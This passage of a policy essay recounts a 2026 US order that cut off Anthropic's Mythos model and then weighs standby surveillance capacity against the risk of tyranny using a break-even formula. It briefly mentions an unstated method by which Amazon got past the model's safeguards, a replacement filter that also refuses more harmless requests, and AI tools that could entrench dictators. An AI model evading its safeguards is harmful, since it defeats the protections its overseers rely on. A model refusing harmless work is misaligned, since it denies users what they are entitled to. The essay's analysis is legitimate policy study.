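Some evidence points the other way. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). But that request came before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after it had launched.

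The order would count as misuse if officials issued it mainly to punish Anthropic. I don't think the public evidence settles whether they did. Officials may have feared the model and also disliked the company, and an outsider can't tell whether they would have given more time to a company they liked.

### Who lost access

Anthropic's older models kept working, and the error message Willison received recommended one of them, so most users still had service, but of lower quality. Some lost much more. Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company, relied on developers in Canada who used Anthropic's models. It sued the government on June 23, claiming "existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

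The order also undermined its own purpose. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Organizations that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their systems also lost access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access.

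Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that allied governments had begun to rely on Mythos to protect critical systems. A week before the order, the White House had issued a memorandum saying that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American national security personnel depend. Washington then made Anthropic disable Mythos for allies that relied on it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight".

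The cutoff affected Americans too, partly because Anthropic had no way to check nationality quickly. With such a check it could have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to collect identity records on a very large number of people. A more precise cutoff would thus have required more surveillance, and the records could later have been used for other purposes.

### How it ended

The shutdown was arranged in about a day but took 18 days to undo. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on June 18 what criteria he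 would use to lift the order and who would decide. The order said only that it would last "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick accepted these promises, although it was still possible to bypass the safeguards. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

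Neither a court nor a vote in Congress forced him to back down. Legion dropped its lawsuit once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided in that case whether using a model is an export. Kessler's hearing took place after the controls ended. Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

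Publicity probably also helped. Is-informed letters are secret, but Anthropic announced this one the same evening, and millions of users would have noticed the missing model anyway. Nothing similar would alert people targeted by secret surveillance, and few would have a company worth $965 billion to argue for them. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a misused surveillance system would be switched off as quickly.

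It is also only one case. Even if future cases were just like this one, a single reversal within three weeks would be compatible with a chance of such a reversal as low as 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. No one outside the government knows whether the order prevented an attack. No attack became public, but that would also be true if there had never been a serious danger.

The order may have had its largest effect on companies that did not receive it. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". One person told Axios that this amounted to a licensing regime, because no company would dare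 defy the White House. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced six weeks after the letter, would at least require a specified type of incident before the government could act. Rozenshtein and Anthropic want Congress to replace improvised orders with a law that sets clear standards and a fair process.

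## How can the danger of being unready be weighed against the danger of misuse?

Clear standards and a fair process would make an emergency power harder to misuse, but some danger would remain, and a society has to decide whether the protection is worth that danger. Nobody knows the numbers, so arithmetic can't settle the question, but it can show which estimates matter most and how far apart two people's estimates must be before they reach opposite conclusions.

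### A break-even rule

Building a standby capacity is worthwhile if its expected benefit in a year exceeds its expected cost:

q × s × C > m × T + r

- q is the yearly chance that offense dominance appears with too little warning to build a system from scratch.
- s is the amount by which a ready system raises the chance of surviving that emergency. It is 0.3 if the chance rises from 20 to 50 percent.
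- C is the loss from the catastrophe.
- m is the yearly chance of misuse that the system adds, beyond the chance that would exist without it.
- T is the loss from misuse.
- r is the yearly running cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.2 percent, s is 0.3, m is 0.5 percent, and misuse is a fifth as bad as the catastrophe, so T is 0.2C. The benefit is 0.002 × 0.3 × C, or 0.0006C a year. The expected loss from misuse is 0.005 × 0.2C, or 0.001C a year, so the society should not build the system even if it costs nothing to run. If safeguards cut m to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.0002C, which is less than the benefit. The benefit and the expected loss are equal when m is 0.3 percent.

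Over fifty years, a yearly chance of misuse (m) of 0.5 percent adds up to about 22 percent, and an m of 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. The emergency has about a 10 percent chance of arriving in the same period, and the system would avert catastrophe in only three out of ten emergencies. At the higher m, building the system is therefore worthwhile only if the catastrophe is more than about eight times as bad as misuse, but in the example it is five times as bad.

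Doubling q has the same effect on the comparison as doubling s, but q is more uncertain. Since s can't exceed 1, a guess of 0.3 can be too low by a factor of at most about 3.3. A guess at q or m could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The earlier assumption that each four-year government has a 3 percent chance of being willing to misuse the system works out at about 0.76 percent a year, but that figure was also invented.

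Running costs matter less if C includes the value of lives. In a post for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan uses a standard figure of $10 million per life. Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, which makes C at least $12,000 trillion. The benefit in the example is then $7.2 trillion a year. With m at 0.1 percent, the expected loss from misuse is $2.4 trillion, and Bostrom's full panopticon would add $1.1 trillion in running costs, so the benefit of building still exceeds the total. At $1 million per life, the benefit is only $0.72 trillion, and the running costs alone exceed it.

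### How long would a tyranny last?

The size of T depends mostly on how long the misuse lasts. Suppose 95 percent of cases end within a few decades and cause a loss of 0.05C, while 5 percent become permanent tyrannies three times as bad as the catastrophe. The average loss is then about 0.2C, the value used in the example, and three-quarters of it comes from the permanent cases. If 10 percent of cases became permanent, T would rise to about 0.35C.

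A tyranny can be worse than the catastrophe because civilization might recover from losing 15 percent of its people but never escape the tyranny. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form", as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse. If every misuse led to such a dystopia and T equaled C, even an m of 0.1 percent would be too high.

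Even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). *Stable totalitarianism* reports that war, resistance and failed succession plans usually brought them down. Ordinary authoritarian governments, which control much less of their subjects' lives, have lasted much longer.

Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, argues that the totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer, though he admits there are very few cases to learn from. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved.

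Succession was the weak point of the Soviet and Chinese regimes. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping moved China toward a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. Caplan thinks such leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep out that knowledge by isolating itself, but it then learns little from abroad and falls behind rivals who may eventually overthrow it. A world tyranny could stagnate without that risk because it would have no rivals.

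If Caplan is right, surveillance affects the chance of tyranny more than its duration. He doubts that better surveillance would prolong a totalitarian regime, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep people afraid after Stalin's death. The danger to the Soviet regime came from hidden skeptics inside the party. He thinks a regime would gain more from technologies that solve the succession problem, such as brain scans, genetic screening of party members, and drugs that keep a dictator alive.

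AI might solve it too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions AI lie detection, which could expose the hidden skeptics, and AI officials who would always stay loyal. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that digital rulers would not age. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all human mental work would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values exactly, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or more.

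These arguments concern what a regime could do much more than how likely it is to happen. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he calls his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, accepts that a global surveillance state could probably survive popular revolutions, but points out that the Soviet Union and China became less despotic without a popular revolution.

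Foreign rivals might also become a weaker check on a tyranny. In a toy example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, two economies follow the same accelerating growth curve, but one is further along it. The leader starts about 2.7 times as large as its rival, and is 20 times as large after one unit of time and about 150 times after two. A tyranny with that kind of lead would have little to fear from freer countries.

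#### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He also estimates the chance under particular conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5 percent |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1 percent |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25 percent |
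| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3 percent |
| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10 percent |

Caplan's estimate of 25 percent, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.03 percent a year, far below the 0.5 percent in the worked example. But his estimate leaves out local and temporary tyrannies. With m at 0.03 percent and the other values unchanged, building the capacity would be the worse choice only if T were more than twice C. T could easily be that large if, as Caplan suggests, an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

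His estimates imply that the number of independent countries matters more than any other factor he considered. A national standby capacity, in a world that still has many free countries, could do terrible harm to the people under it but would be unlikely to produce a permanent tyranny. A capacity that required a world government would be far more likely to produce one. But the 250-fold gap between 0.1 and 25 percent is one economist's judgment, and a world in which countries merge would probably differ from today's in many other ways.

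Misuse could also leave a society less safe from the original danger. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people under regimes like his are afraid to report bad news. He concedes that these governments are good at mobilizing against threats they take seriously. Officials running a captured surveillance system might therefore be well equipped to stop an attack but too afraid to report that one was coming.

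### Does building add to the danger at all?

Only the chance of misuse that standby capacity adds belongs in m, because part of the risk exists without it. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, warns that AI-assisted surveillance, persuasion and control could let small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule. A ruler with those tools might not need to inherit a standby system. If a would-be dictator could build his own within a year, inheriting one would mainly save him up to a year of work.

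For some projects m could be negative, because a careful system might prevent a more dangerous one from being built in panic, or catch people plotting a coup. Caplan reports Bostrom's suggestion that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that a world democracy would still have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, and that no free countries would then remain outside it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarian actors could capture international bodies set up to monitor dangerous technologies.

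For a full standby capacity, m is probably positive, because the system would give its holders coverage and response forces that no government now has. It is more plausibly negative for a law that adds controls to an existing database. For example, the FBI made misuse harder without collecting anything new when it required its staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data. As Bostrom argues, a positive m can be worth accepting if it is small enough.

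Surveillance could also reduce the system's benefit by radicalizing people, as Ćirković fears. Suppose the society would lose 80 percent of emergencies without the system and 50 percent with it. If surveillance doubled the apocalyptic residual and so raised the risk by about 8 percent, the 50 percent would become 54 percent, and the gain would shrink from 30 to 26 percentage points. Radicalization would have to raise the risk by 60 percent to cancel the benefit.

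### What safeguards cost

Safeguards that slow or block activation lower s as well as m. At the values in the example, cutting m by 0.1 percentage points saves 0.0002C a year, and so does raising s by 0.1. The safeguards that cut m from 0.5 to 0.1 percent would therefore be worth having even if they reduced s from 0.3 to just over 0.1. If s fell below 0.1, the system would again do more harm than good, because it would be too slow or unreliable to outweigh the remaining risk of misuse.

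A bad safeguard can lower s without reducing m much. If activation requires all seven key holders and each has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, s falls from 0.3 to about 0.14. But a usurper who controls all seven can still activate the system. Rules that staff get around by sharing passwords may also delay a legitimate response while barely hindering misuse.

Other safeguards, such as public logs, audits after the fact and automatic deactivation, reduce protection almost not at all because they can work without delaying the first response. Automatic deactivation also applies to the period when, according to the guardianship model, temptation is greatest. These safeguards are less useful against someone who no longer cares whether the public finds out.

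### Four degrees of readiness

A society can also prepare without building a full system. The comparison below keeps q at 0.2 percent and T at 0.2C and leaves out running costs. The values of s and m are again illustrative. The last three columns are in hundred-thousandths of C per year.

| Degree of readiness | s | m | Benefit | Loss from misuse | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and drafted laws only | 0.03 | 0.005 percent | 6 | 1 | +5 |
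| Narrow systems for one technology | 0.12 | 0.02 percent | 24 | 4 | +20 |
| Full system, built but unpowered | 0.2 | 0.3 percent | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Full system running at a low level | 0.3 | 0.5 percent | 60 | 100 | −40 |

Plans and drafted laws are of little use to a usurper, and they have a benefit that the table omits. If a plan cuts the time needed to build a system from eight years to four, the system can be ready for some emergencies that would otherwise have come too soon, which lowers q.

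The value of s for narrow systems assumes a 40 percent chance that the technology they guard is the one that turns dangerous, and that in that case they work as well as the full system. Their m is low because they reveal little about political opponents. Narrow powers can still be used beyond their intended purpose, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. But that order cut off two AI models for less than three weeks, so T is probably smaller for narrow systems than the table assumes.

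An unpowered system has fewer insiders than a running one and less opportunity for function creep, but it is also more likely to fail when someone switches it on. A usurper with a few months to spare can repair and test it, while a government facing an attack cannot. Leaving the system off therefore hinders a government in an emergency more than it hinders a patient usurper.

On these assumptions, narrow systems offer the best trade-off between readiness and added danger. Narrow systems and plans each add 0.06 to s for every 0.01 percentage points they add to m, but narrow systems provide four times as much protection in total. Full systems add less than 0.01 to s for the same increase in m. A society could sensibly have both plans and narrow systems, since plans would cover some of the dangers that narrow systems miss.

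The ranking depends on how likely it is that the danger comes from a technology someone thought to guard. If that chance is below about 15 percent, rather than 40, plans alone have a better balance than narrow systems alone. Narrow systems may do nothing against a weapon that needs only common materials, as in "easy nukes". The choice would then be between plans and a full system running at a low level, and the full system would have the better balance only if its m were below about 0.27 percent. To have a better balance than narrow systems at the values in the table, the full system would need an m below 0.2 percent.

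Another reason to start with only plans and narrow systems is that a society can add a full system later if q appears to be rising, but may find it hard to dismantle one it has already built. This advantage disappears if the attack itself is the first sign that q has risen.

### Objections to doing the sum

#### The numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured q, s, m or T, and putting guesses into an equation can make them look like knowledge. Caplan defends numerical guesses because they show which risk worries someone more. A person might call two risks "serious" but put one at 2 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. People who give explicit numbers are also obliged to revise them when new evidence arrives. Caplan adds that the lack of precise estimates is a poor reason to take tyranny less seriously than asteroids, whose risks scientists can calculate much better.

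This is a good defense of stating one's assumptions, but it doesn't make the result reliable. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.2 or 2 percent. The average is 0.74 percent, which raises the benefit of building now to about 0.0022C, more than the expected loss from misuse of 0.001C. But if m is also uncertain, and equally likely to be 0.05, 0.5 or 5 percent, its average is 1.85 percent. The expected loss rises to 0.0037C, and building now is again the worse choice. In both cases the highest guess accounts for nine-tenths of the average, so the outcome depends mostly on the extreme possibilities that people understand least.

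The sum is therefore more useful for finding thresholds than for producing a verdict. People can more easily discuss whether m could plausibly be below 0.3 percent than agree on its exact value. Thresholds also show which disagreements don't affect the decision. Two people who put m at 0.01 and 0.1 percent differ by a factor of ten, but with the other values in the example, both would build the standby capacity.

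#### The holders will choose the numbers

An agency that wants the system can exaggerate q by claiming secret knowledge of the threat. Doubling q from 0.2 to 0.4 percent would reverse the first answer in the worked example. The chance of a decade without an emergency is about 98 percent at the lower value and 96 percent at the higher one, so the public would learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about which value was right.

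Officials could exaggerate a threat even without a calculation, and critics can at least challenge a published number. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risks, asks scholars to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, use more varied approaches and make the judgment of such risks more democratic. A legislature could apply this by having people outside the agency, including members of groups that the system might target, estimate m. It could also refuse to build the system unless the calculation favored building it with the skeptics' values as well as with the agency's. Legislators with access to secret evidence about q could reduce the difficulty it creates, but not remove it.

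#### Liberty and consent

Some people would object to weighing expected costs against expected benefits even if everyone agreed on the numbers. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do to others and may not be traded for a larger total benefit. On this view, a state may not film innocent people in their homes merely because the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Nozick left open whether rights hold even when violating them would prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and losing a city or a billion people would surely count. But a standby capacity responds to a small chance of such horror, which is a weaker justification for violating rights than the certainty of it.

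The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Suppose a minority of 10 percent would suffer 80 percent of the harm from misuse, while everyone would benefit equally from protection. With m at 0.1 percent, the average person's expected gain is three times their expected loss. Members of the minority have eight times the average expected loss, which is more than two and a half times their expected gain. A majority could correctly judge that the system serves their own interests and approve it in a fair vote, even though the minority would expect to lose from it.

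Neither surveillance nor going without it can have unanimous consent, since some people would be watched without agreeing to it and others would die in an attack without having agreed to go unprotected. Periodic votes requiring a large majority are a partial substitute, and separate consent from the groups most at risk would be a better one. But consent does not guarantee a good outcome. Ord's types of dystopia, as the EA Forum summarizes them, include one that most of the people living in it want.

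Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) suggests a different objection. Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if he never uses it, as a slave is unfree under a kind master. On this view, a standby capacity could harm liberty every year even if no one misused it. One reply is to add that harm to the right side of the rule. In the safer version of the example, the benefit exceeds the expected loss from misuse by 0.0004C, so before running costs, a yearly loss of liberty larger than that would justify rejecting the system. Another reply draws on Pettit's own view that power does not dominate people who effectively control it. The harm would then be smaller if the public and the courts could actually stop the holders, but safeguards that existed only on paper would not reduce it.
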